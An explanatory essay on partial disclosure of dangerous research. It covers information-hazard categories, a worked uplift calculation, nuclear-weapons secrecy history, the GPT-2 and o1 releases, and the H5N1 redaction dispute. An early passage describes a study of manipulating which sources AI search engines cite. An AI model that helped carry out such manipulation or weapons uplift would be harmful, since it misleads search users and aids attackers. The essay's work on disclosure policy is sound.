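# Does redacting or simplifying dangerous AI research make it less useful to attackers?

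## What partial disclosure is and how its effect can be measured

Partial disclosure means publishing a finding while withholding some of its content from some or all readers. Scientists and engineers use it when a result could help someone do harm, most often in dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Nuclear physicists practised it during the Second World War, and virologists, software-security researchers and, more recently, AI researchers have debated it since. Its defenders hold that a paper without its methods still warns the public and gives attackers little help. Its critics reply that attackers work out the missing details, while honest researchers have to do without them.

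A researcher who finds something dangerous can publish all of it, which lets colleagues check the result and defenders start work, but also gives attackers the same information. Staying silent leaves defenders unaware of a danger that someone else may soon find. Most researchers who face this choice disclose only part of what they found. For example, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how public posts can sway which sources AI search engines cite, including which targets are worth most to a manipulator and how much the choice of platform matters. It publishes the measurements but withholds the post-generation templates and other tooling. The paper argues that because companies already sell this kind of manipulation, the measurements would help defenders more than manipulators, and that without them nobody could tell how serious the problem is. This argument depends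 on guesses about what attackers already have and what the withheld templates would add. Such guesses can be expressed as numbers, and most of this section explains how.

### The practices

Redaction removes chosen passages, data or methods from an otherwise complete text. The reader still gets the argument and the results, and can usually see that something is missing. A summary keeps the conclusions and drops most of the detail. Delay withholds all or part of the text until a date or an event such as the release of a fix. Tiered access gives readers different amounts of detail depending on vetting.

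Plain-language rewriting differs from other forms of partial disclosure because it may remove no information. It restates a text so that non-specialists can follow it, which makes whatever information remains easier to use. People tend to think of lay versions as milder because they are usually also shorter, and shortening does remove information.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, arranges the main options for releasing AI safety research on a four-step ladder: full public release, public release with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. With delayed release, researchers announce at once that a restricted result exists and why they are restricting it, then release the material when the risk has fallen or a mitigation exists. Navaie would also have a named committee sign a record of every decision to withhold. The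 record would cover who could misuse the material and at what scale, how plausible and severe the harm is, whether redaction or vetted access would reduce it, which step applies, and when to reconsider. Besides supporting accountability, such records would set down in advance what the researchers expected a cut to achieve, so someone could later check whether it did.

### What each practice takes out

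Most writers on this subject now use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vocabulary. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards in several ways, including by the form the information takes.

A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs. Feasibility information, the knowledge that something can be done, is also an idea hazard. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to a potent idea that is already public. An attacker has to search among countless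 ways of doing harm, and an expert's published concern shortens that search. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) report in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme. A *template hazard* comes from information that nobody states outright. Bostrom's examples are a firm's processes and structure, which a rival might copy, and a bad role model.

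Bostrom's scheme fits research papers well enough, though he did not write it for analyzing them. The data are the sequences, code, settings and protocols. The idea is usually in the abstract and often in the title. The template is what the team tried, in what order, and with what mix of skills. The attention comes from the paper's existence and any press coverage.

Redaction removes data but leaves the idea and much of the template. It may also add to the attention hazard because, as Bostrom observes, an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden information is valuable. A summary removes both the data and the template but conveys the idea in the form that is easiest to pass on. Tiered access withholds data from unvetted readers, who in effect get a redacted paper or a summary. Delay withholds everything for as long as the researchers say nothing, but if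 they follow Navaie's last step and announce the restriction, they reveal some of the idea and draw some attention on the first day. Plain-language rewriting alone does not remove the data, idea, template or attention hazard.

So these practices mainly protect data, and none of them can take back the idea once anything substantial is public. How much this matters depends on which part of the finding was hard to come by. Lewis and colleagues compare a harmful project to a puzzle in which the most hazardous piece is the hardest to find, because supplying it saves the attacker the most work. That piece could be an innovation with broad uses or tacit knowledge, the skill gained by practice that written accounts do not fully convey, rather than an experimental result. If they are right, removing an easily found piece does little to hinder an attacker, however alarming it looks.

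### Uplift, and the share of it that a cut removes

Uplift is the rise in an actor's chance of causing harm that is due to a publication or tool, compared with what the actor could do without it. For a publication:

U = p(harm with the publication) − p(harm without it)

The second term is easy to forget, but a paper full of frightening material can have an uplift near zero if anyone able to use the material could have found it elsewhere.

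To judge a partial version, one compares its uplift with that of the full text. The share of uplift removed is

R = 1 − U(partial) / U(full)

R is 100% if the partial version gives attackers nothing they didn't already have, and 0% if it helps them as much as the full text does. R can also be negative, as shown below.

Take an invented case, with ten expert groups and a thousand novices who all want to do the same harm.

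| | Nothing published | Full text | Redacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, each expert group | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Chance of success, each novice | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Expected successes, 10 expert groups | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Expected successes, 1,000 novices | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Expected successes, total | 0.6 | 7.5 | 2.2 |

The full text adds 7.5 − 0.6 = 6.9 expected successes and the redacted text adds 2.2 − 0.6 = 1.6, so R is 1 − 1.6/6.9, or about 77%. This average combines very different results for experts and novices. Each expert group gains 20 percentage points from the full text and 15 from the redacted one, so R is 98% for novices but only 25% for experts, who know enough to supply most of what is missing.

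The overall figure therefore depends heavily on who the attackers are and how much damage each kind can do. If a successful expert group causes ten times the harm of a successful novice, the full text adds 24.9 units of harm and the redacted text adds 15.1, so R drops to 39% for the same redaction.

R depends just as much on reconstruction, which means working out the withheld content from public information. If novices can rebuild the missing detail, perhaps by combining scattered sources that are individually harmless, and their chance of success rises to 0.3%, the redacted text yields 5.0 expected successes and R falls to about 36%. A plain-language rewrite that keeps the full content but makes it easier for novices to follow increases uplift instead. If it doubles their chance of success to 1%, expected successes rise to 12.5 and uplift rises from 6.9 to 11.9, so R is about minus 72%.

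R also doesn't account for time. If novices need a year to rebuild the missing detail, R is 77% during that year and 36% afterwards, and no single figure describes both periods. Delay therefore needs its own measure, which is the time between publication and the moment when attackers have the withheld part. How useful that time is depends on what defenders do with it. If a software maker can ship a fix in six weeks, a two-month delay may be enough, but if no remedy is in sight, attackers are only held up for those two months.

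The arithmetic depends on how uplift is defined, and writers on the subject do not agree on a definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the think tank RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute applies the word to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift as a ratio, performance with assistance divided by performance without. On the invented figures, the full text multiplies a novice's chance of success by 50 and an expert group's by only 5, though the expert group gains about forty times as much in percentage points. The ratio is useful for flagging people who could do nothing before, because it becomes infinite when the baseline is zero. Vaccaro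 and colleagues treat this as a warning that a tool has created a new kind of threat. The difference in percentage points is safer for adding up expected harm across groups.

The second caution is that the example holds the number of attackers fixed, but an attention hazard changes that number. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, allows for this in a similarly structured risk model of lone attackers who try to start an epidemic. The model sorts people into three groups by scientific training and multiplies the size of each group by its chance of technical success, the share who would try, and some other terms. In the scenario where AI systems coach would-be attackers, Righetti doubles the share who would try in the two less skilled groups. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic in that scenario rises from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range for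 the second figure of 0.15% to roughly 13%. An estimate of R for a real paper would probably be at least as uncertain.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, a program that writes text, for fear of misuse. Supporters and critics of the decision both took their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software maker time to fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether those arguments apply to AI and gives a general account of when disclosure helps attackers more than defenders.

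Shevlane and Dafoe consider two factors on the attackers' side. The first is *counterfactual possession*, meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it independently or sharing it among themselves. If they would, the baseline term in the uplift formula is already high and publication adds little. The second is attackers' ability to absorb and apply the research. They have to come across it and understand it, which depends partly on how the authors present it, and they may need much more than the paper to apply it. The people who gain most are therefore those who can use the knowledge but could not have found it themselves, a band of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

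The zone shifts with what researchers release. An appendix to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes this shift for AI papers. A deep insight is most useful to capable actors who nearly reached it themselves. Code is most useful to less capable actors, since strong teams could rebuild it from the paper. Trained model weights help people who could not afford the training. The gap between 25% and 98% in the invented example arises for the same reason, because the redaction removed a part that experts could supply and novices could not.

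Researchers often say that another group will soon publish the same result, so their own paper changes nothing. Applied literally, the uplift formula gives the same answer, with U close to zero. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument because every group in a field could make it, and the whole field would then publish. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This seems right as a guide to policy, but it means measuring the effect of a norm rather than of a single paper. Anyone estimating R should state which of the two they are measuring.

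For defenders, the account again starts with whether they already had the knowledge and whether they can use it. It then adds how many people will work on a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Remedies differ greatly between fields. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. In 2003, a researcher published a flaw in mechanical locks that let someone derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Defenders gain even less from disclosure in nuclear engineering, since knowing how a centrifuge works does not help anyone build a better bunker.

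Shevlane and Dafoe think much of AI is more like locks than software, in that the weaknesses it exploits are hard to patch. In one fraud, for example, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising one another by voice. The defenders are also often large technology companies with many AI researchers, who might well have reached the insight unaided and so gain less from its publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing does net damage to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They set aside the other benefits of open science, so net damage to security does not by itself settle whether to publish.

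R is useful only where full publication would, on balance, help attackers. If publication leads to a fix that attackers cannot get round, harm may be less likely with the paper than without it. In that case, U for the full text is negative, and R, as a "share of uplift removed", has no sensible meaning. A redaction that slowed the fix would do harm, even if it also slowed the attackers.

The framework says in which direction each consideration pushes. It supplies no magnitudes, and those have to come from experiments or from cases.

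### How rarely anyone has measured uplift

Few experiments exist, and the best-known ones concern AI models. Vaccaro and colleagues collected the public evaluations that compare how well people perform harmful tasks, or harmless substitutes for them, with and without a language model. Of the nine they list, eight deal with biological, chemical or similar weapons and one with a cybersecurity exercise. Four give no sample size, and data were released for only one. Where a ratio is reported for the model's effect, it ranges from 0.94, a slight hindrance, to 2.5. The researchers did not look for studies of publications, so someone may have compared readers of a full paper with readers of a redacted one. But their review shows that there is little evidence even on whether language models help people perform harmful tasks, which companies and governments have had strong reasons to study.

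The explanation is partly legal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that testing AI assistance with weapons, or publishing such tests, may breach national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and that the results can be information hazards. Researchers therefore use harmless proxy tasks instead, and much of the other relevant data is classified. A trial that gave volunteers a dangerous paper, in full or with cuts, would face the same obstacles.

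Trials that measure the effect directly are also expensive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what was then the largest public trial with hands-on laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 novices had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to work on tasks that stand in for a dual-use virology procedure. Half could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. The core sequence was completed by four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is about as compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate as with AI doubling it. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real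 biological laboratory* (2025), which reports one such pilot, acknowledges that studies of this kind cannot rely on ordinary statistical significance and have to combine their counts with what observers saw.

Tests on paper or on a computer are cheaper and can give different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used two cohorts, of 10 and 47 people, and found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, also went no further than written plans. Its 527 participants drafted plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model, and specialists graded the plans blind. Only the radiological plans improved enough to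 cross the threshold the team had set beforehand, and the model no longer crossed it after the developer added safeguards.

Gupta and colleagues excluded complete novices, who could not act on the guidance, and people with substantial training, who might manage without it. That is a sensible choice for a company deciding whether to release a model to the public. But it makes the study less useful for judging redaction, which may barely slow trained people.

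Experiments look very unlikely to fill this gap. With the invented figures, a trial would need roughly 1,800 novices in each arm to distinguish a novice's 0.5% from 0.02%, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing an expert group's 25% from 20% would take about 1,100 groups in each arm, but the example has only ten. Most of what we know about redaction comes instead from cases where someone published part of a finding and others watched what happened.

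## Announcing that something works while withholding how

The most restrictive form of partial disclosure is to announce that something works but withhold the method. Rivals still learn that the goal is reachable, which gives officials a reason to fund the work. If the announcement also names the general approach, researchers know where to look first.

An invented example shows when knowing that something works matters more than knowing how. A government thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain weapon is possible. The weapon would be worth 50 units, and trying to build it would cost 10. The expected gain is 5, less than the cost, so the government does nothing. Stolen plans that cut the cost to 6 would not change the decision while the government still doubted the weapon could work. But if a rival demonstrates the weapon, the expected gain rises to 50, and the government will spend the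 full 10 even without plans. A government that is already convinced and building would gain nothing from the demonstration but would save 4 with the plans.

So knowing that something works matters most to people who doubt it is possible, while details matter most to those already working on it. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since good plans are themselves evidence that the thing is possible. The early history of nuclear weapons includes several cases where they were separate.

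### Neutrons and graphite

By early 1939 physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, but not whether the split released enough new neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to get laboratories outside the dictatorships to withhold their results on this question. The historian Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) how close he came. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University held back its papers, and leading British physicists promised support. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, partly because a mistaken news release had led them to think the key result was already public in America. In April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, higher than the true figure of about 2.5.

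Nobody could have built a bomb or a reactor from that number, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union too. This is the clearest case in this section of publication causing rivals to start research.

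The case also shows that researchers can be wrong when they justify publishing by saying that somebody else soon will. Joliot's team and Fermi both believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem. According to Weart, only one other group, at Columbia, was running a similar experiment, and it had offered to keep quiet.

Szilard had more success the following year. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Graphite was cheap and plentiful, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too much. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured the absorption and found it very low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the group's work, sided with Szilard, and the result stayed secret.

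In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg. Their figure for carbon was two and a half times Fermi's, and Bothe advised against graphite. The German project turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure could have put the Germans on a different track and might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

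*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives a different account of why Germany gave up on graphite, based on translated German reports and wartime measurements recalculated with modern data. Bothe's graphite, the purest that German industry made in quantity, contained roughly two to five times as much boron as the American samples, and boron absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it acknowledged the impurity but still rejected graphite, because purer carbon was "practically impossible" to produce. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and its steel industry needed all the coke it could get.

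The American experience supports them. Even after Fermi knew that pure carbon worked, he could not yet build a reactor. Szilard was still puzzling over missing boron in early 1941, and he thought other moderators looked more promising. The project got its graphite only after physicists found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania and used the highest wartime priority to take over a manufacturer's production. Park and colleagues argue that Fermi's encouraging first result was probably right by accident, because errors in the experiment offset the effect of impurities.

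Szilard's silence probably deprived the Germans of some encouragement, but it is hard to see how it kept them from building a reactor. Bothe's margin of error was wide enough that, by a colleague's calculation, a graphite reactor might still work. A German physicist who had read that Fermi's graphite absorbed far fewer neutrons would have had good grounds to suspect the sample and ask for a better one in early 1941, before the army lost patience. After the war, a Siemens manager claimed that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. But a small quantity would have helped only with measurements, and the first American reactor required an order of 250 tons.

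Withholding the carbon measurement may have mattered more in the Soviet Union. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) quotes an account of a November 1940 review of the field, in which the physicist Igor Kurchatov mentioned carbon only as a possible moderator, if its absorption turned out to be small enough. Fermi and Anderson had measured that absorption in the spring of 1940. By 1943 Kurchatov had people working on a graphite reactor, but by then Soviet spies had been sending reports on the Allied work for more than a year.

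### Flerov and the missing papers

By the end of 1940, American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Someone who knew the field well enough to expect new papers could infer from such a widespread silence that research was being withheld.

In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. They reported it in an American journal, and no American responded. After the German invasion Flerov joined the Soviet air force as an engineer. In 1942 he searched the foreign journals and, according to the Linda Hall Library, found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He concluded that both sides must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

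Flerov learned nothing about method from the gap. He could infer only that foreign governments took the idea seriously enough to hide it. He already believed in the idea and needed an argument to use on officials. His inference was sound, but its effect is much less certain than popular versions of the story suggest. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Sergei Kaftanov, the state's representative for science, and Kurchatov did each receive one.

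By then the Soviet government had better evidence. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013) note in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of the institute where Flerov had worked, that by October 1941 Soviet intelligence had the text of a British government report on the military use of atomic energy. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet officials had assumed an atomic weapon was a long way off until the spies' reports changed their minds. The State Defence Committee ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942. Flerov's letters may have helped persuade officials to consider the spies' reports, but nobody can tell how the committee would have acted without the letters.

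In February 1941 the physicist V. A. Maslov proposed military work on uranium to the Soviet defence commissar in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941). He based his case on recent research papers, most of them published abroad, so the Soviet idea of a bomb did not come from the Americans' silence. The Americans stopped publishing after the general idea was out, and their silence could protect only what they found later. It did some good there. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Weart calls the paper a possible "essential clue" for the Germans.

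### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

The Soviet programme of 1942 was small. Its central laboratory had about a hundred staff in 1944, including support workers. In September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, pleading for more support. Kurchatov had spent the previous month studying about 3,000 pages of new material on the foreign work, but still described the state of the Soviet effort as completely unsatisfactory.

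The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and two weeks later Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. *Stalin and the bomb* (Holloway, 1994), the standard history, dates the crash programme from this moment, when the Americans had shown that a bomb could be built. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* likewise describes Hiroshima as the point when a research effort became a high-priority industrial one.

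This is close to the invented example above. Thousands of pages of stolen detail had not persuaded Stalin to fund a full programme, but the bombing of Hiroshima, which demonstrated that the weapon worked, did so within two weeks. The comparison is imperfect because the bombing also showed that a rival had the weapon and was willing to use it, which raised the value of having one, and because Germany's defeat had freed people and factories. Some of the new urgency came from fear, so an announcement without a threat behind it would have had less effect.

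The hydrogen bomb is a second case. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb and spied for the Soviet Union, passed on early American ideas for a thermonuclear weapon. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), which draws on Russian archives, spies' reports first got Soviet scientists interested in such a weapon, but the main American design they described did not work. Soviet scientists kept trying to make a version of it work until early 1954. Fuchs had also handed over one idea that later proved central, but for years neither Soviet nor American scientists saw its importance. The details were of little use to Soviet scientists who did not know which parts worked. The American tests of 1952 and 1954, and President Truman's earlier decision to go ahead with the weapon, made the Soviet effort more urgent, although Soviet designers learned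 nothing of interest about the design from the 1952 test.

Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released a book-length account of how it had made the bomb. The physicist Henry Smyth had written it during the war, and it is usually called the Smyth Report. Smyth and a colleague, Richard Tolman, worked under rules that were the first declassification criteria for nuclear weapons. To appear, an item had to help readers understand the project or be of real scientific use. It also had to pass at least one further test:

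- competent scientists already knew it, or could deduce it from public knowledge together with the fact that the project had succeeded;
- it had no real bearing on the production of bombs;
- a group of fifteen scientists could discover it within a year in a reasonably equipped college laboratory.

These rules are surprisingly modern because they treat the project's success as public information and are concerned with what a competent reader could work out from it. The last test also sets a standard for reconstruction in terms of people, equipment and time.

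The report covered physics in some detail but included much less about chemistry, metallurgy and the bomb itself. Wellerstein, in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), quotes an April 1945 letter in which Smyth explained what had been cut from an earlier draft, including the discussion of ordnance work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to protect such details. He worried less about the big picture, such as which ways of producing bomb material had succeeded, because he thought newspapers would soon piece it together. Critics at the time thought this was backwards. They argued that a country that knew which methods worked would solve the details along the way, and that knowing what had succeeded and failed could save it years of false starts. The report also revealed that graphite worked in reactors, which Szilard had fought to hide. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military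 Purposes*, described the early purchase of graphite to measure carbon's absorption and the large graphite reactors that the project later built.

One late cut went badly wrong. The Army's first edition, of about a thousand copies, mentioned that an unforeseen effect had very nearly stopped the plutonium reactors from running. The effect was poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons. Groves had considered the passage a borderline case. The sentence was missing from the edition Princeton University Press issued in September 1945. In 1948 the physicist Arnold Kramish compared the American editions with the Russian translation. The Soviet translators had worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version included the missing sentence word for word, so they had evidently compared the two American editions and restored it.

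Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had studied the report in great detail, and that the information about poisoning was certainly compromised. The deletion may well have drawn attention to that information, the danger Bostrom saw in visible concealment. Even if it didn't, it was useless because the first edition was already in circulation. A 1945 British edition and a 1947 US government reprint reportedly also kept the deleted sentence.

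No estimate of how much the Smyth Report helped the Soviet project is comparable to those for espionage. Holloway credits Fuchs's information with helping to create the Soviet bomb, and Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that intelligence as a whole saved about a year. Their estimate is not neutral, because they work at the institute that Kurchatov founded, and Russians have argued bitterly over how much credit belongs to the physicists and how much to the spies. Kurchatov had read thousands of pages of secret material, so the report must have contained little that was new to him. But only a small circle could see what the spies had sent, while the report was on open sale in the Soviet Union, where any engineer joining the project could read it. The report was probably most useful to the Soviet project as a textbook and as official confirmation that the stolen papers were not a trick.

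Experts could also fill some of the report's gaps. After it came out, a group of University of Pennsylvania physicists, none of whom had worked on the bomb, held seminars to work out its physics. They turned their notes into a book and submitted it in 1946. One member's child recalled in the Princeton Alumni Weekly that security concerns delayed the book until 1948, and that officials persuaded the group to drop its discussion of implosion, then one of the most sensitive subjects in bomb design. In *The Gulag Archipelago*, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn describes lecturing on the report from memory in a Moscow prison cell. He had forgotten some parts and not understood others. A fellow prisoner, the biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, filled in some of what was missing, though he had been locked up for a year and knew nothing of the bomb.

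### Language models, from GPT-2 to R1

AI developers have followed a similar sequence much faster and with far lower stakes. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2's design, size and performance, along with a small version of the model. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It then released bigger versions in May and August and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is now outdated, but it remains one of the few cases in which outsiders set out to rebuild exactly the part that a developer had withheld.

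In August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size as the largest GPT-2 and with similar performance. They had adapted the public code of another text generator and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The announcement clearly caused this replication, since they said they had set out to copy GPT-2. Larger organisations did not need the announcement to prompt them. The chipmaker Nvidia announced a model of the same general type that month, with more than five times as many parameters. OpenAI's staged release therefore did little to hold back well-equipped laboratories, but it did keep a model of that size from people who could run one but not train one, until Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs.

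GPT-3, the much larger successor that OpenAI described in May 2020, took longer to match in public. OpenAI again published a detailed paper but withheld the trained model, letting customers use it only through its own servers. Meta did not offer researchers a model of the same size until two years later. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models*, Ben Cottier (2022) traced how other developers produced models like GPT-3. The main obstacles were the cost of computing and the shortage of people with the right engineering experience. Few developers copied GPT-3 exactly, and most made their own changes to existing work. Cottier found that published detail did speed them up, but it came from many sources and included datasets, smaller models and software tools as well as papers.

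That makes it hard for one company to slow others down by leaving details out of its own paper. A rival short of computing power is held back by that shortage, not by the missing details, and a rival with enough can probably find a substitute for them in someone else's work. A norm that the whole field followed could have a larger effect.

When OpenAI announced its o1 model on 12 September 2024, it described the general idea but withheld nearly everything else. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make the model reason at length before answering. It also reported that performance kept improving with more training and more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the algorithm or the data, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Competitive advantage was among the reasons it gave, so the secrecy was partly commercial and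 not only a safety measure.

The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model 69 days after OpenAI's announcement. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the announcement, it released R1, which performed about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the trained model and a paper on the method.

The 130 days partly reflect how close DeepSeek already was, so they don't show how long it takes to rebuild a withheld method from nothing. DeepSeek had described the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used for R1 in a February 2024 paper, seven months before o1 appeared. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, some of the missing information came from the product itself, and cutting details from a paper could not have prevented that.

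The announcement probably still helped OpenAI's rivals. DeepSeek's paper credits o1 with introducing the practice of lengthening a model's reasoning to improve its results. It also reports that the team tried, without success, two more elaborate techniques that outsiders had suspected OpenAI of using. OpenAI's secrecy may therefore have led rivals to lose some time on methods that didn't work, but they knew from the announcement that some method did.

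When DeepSeek published the withheld method, it became clear how useful it was to less capable groups. Within days, a small team at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced the central effect in a small model that played a number game, and reported spending less than $30 on computing, though the result was far from a full copy of R1. Groups of that size had known that such training worked since OpenAI's announcement four months earlier, but most of them did not know how to do it.

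## Cutting methods and data out of life-science papers

OpenAI could hide o1's training method because nobody outside the company had seen it. Biologists who find something dangerous usually have a harder time withholding it. Most of them work in universities, discuss results at conferences, and send a complete manuscript to a journal before anyone asks whether it should appear in full. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, dual-use concerns often come to light only when a manuscript is submitted, and only a minority of life-science journals have written policies for assessing them.

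Journal editors deciding whether to cut dangerous methods or data from a paper have nearly always published everything. The longest argument about cutting was in 2011 and 2012, over two bird flu papers that were both eventually published in full. But in 2013, a journal published two papers without their most important data.

### The H5N1 dispute

The H5N1 strain of influenza was devastating bird populations and occasionally infected people, but it did not spread between people. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human infections, and 340 of those patients (59%) had died. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* recounts that scientists disagreed about how far to trust that rate. The virologist Peter Palese thought it was too high because it counted only people ill enough to reach hospital. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm and a colleague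 replied that antibody surveys supported a rate between 30% and 80%.

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a mutated virus that could pass between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done similar work with similar results, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

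*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling the experiment "stupid", its result "very bad news", and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Reporters covered the finding, and before anyone had proposed cutting details from the paper, newspaper readers knew that scientists could make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, and roughly what kind of experiment had done it.

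US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on legitimate research that could be misused, to review both manuscripts. The board had no legal power over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers only after removing key details, which approved researchers would still receive. *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) says these were chiefly the genetic descriptions of the mutations. Other accounts also list the parts of the methods needed to repeat the experiments.

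In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to remove the data and leave the idea, which was already public. It found "significant potential for harm in fully publishing these results" and judged that the harm exceeded the benefits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, said the cuts would prevent replication "by those who would seek to do harm". The board's chair said the board did not mean to withhold the details from anyone with a legitimate need for them. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* also mentions a worry, at first secondary, that honest laboratories might repeat the work and have an accident. Redaction could reduce that risk even if no attacker ever read the paper.

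In a January 2012 reply in *Nature*, Kawaoka argued that H5N1 viruses in the wild were already a threat and that the mutations might arise naturally, so people monitoring outbreaks needed to know which mutations to look for. He also thought redaction would not stop anyone determined, because enough information was already public to make a similar virus.

These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If attackers could already work out the mutations from public information, so could the scientists who monitor outbreaks, and the papers would add little for either group. The reply is strongest if the two groups need different things. A public-health laboratory can check a sample from a dead bird against a published list without repeating the experiments behind it, whereas an attacker with the same list would still have to make the virus, which takes laboratory skill. Kawaoka may well have been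 right about that, in which case the board wanted to cut the part most useful for monitoring.

According to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, the journals said they would accept the cuts only if someone set up a way to give the details to health officials and others who needed them. In January flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. In February a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva led to a letter calling for full publication. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 22 scientists and public-health officials from 11 countries signed it. A few days later the US government asked the board to look at revised manuscripts.

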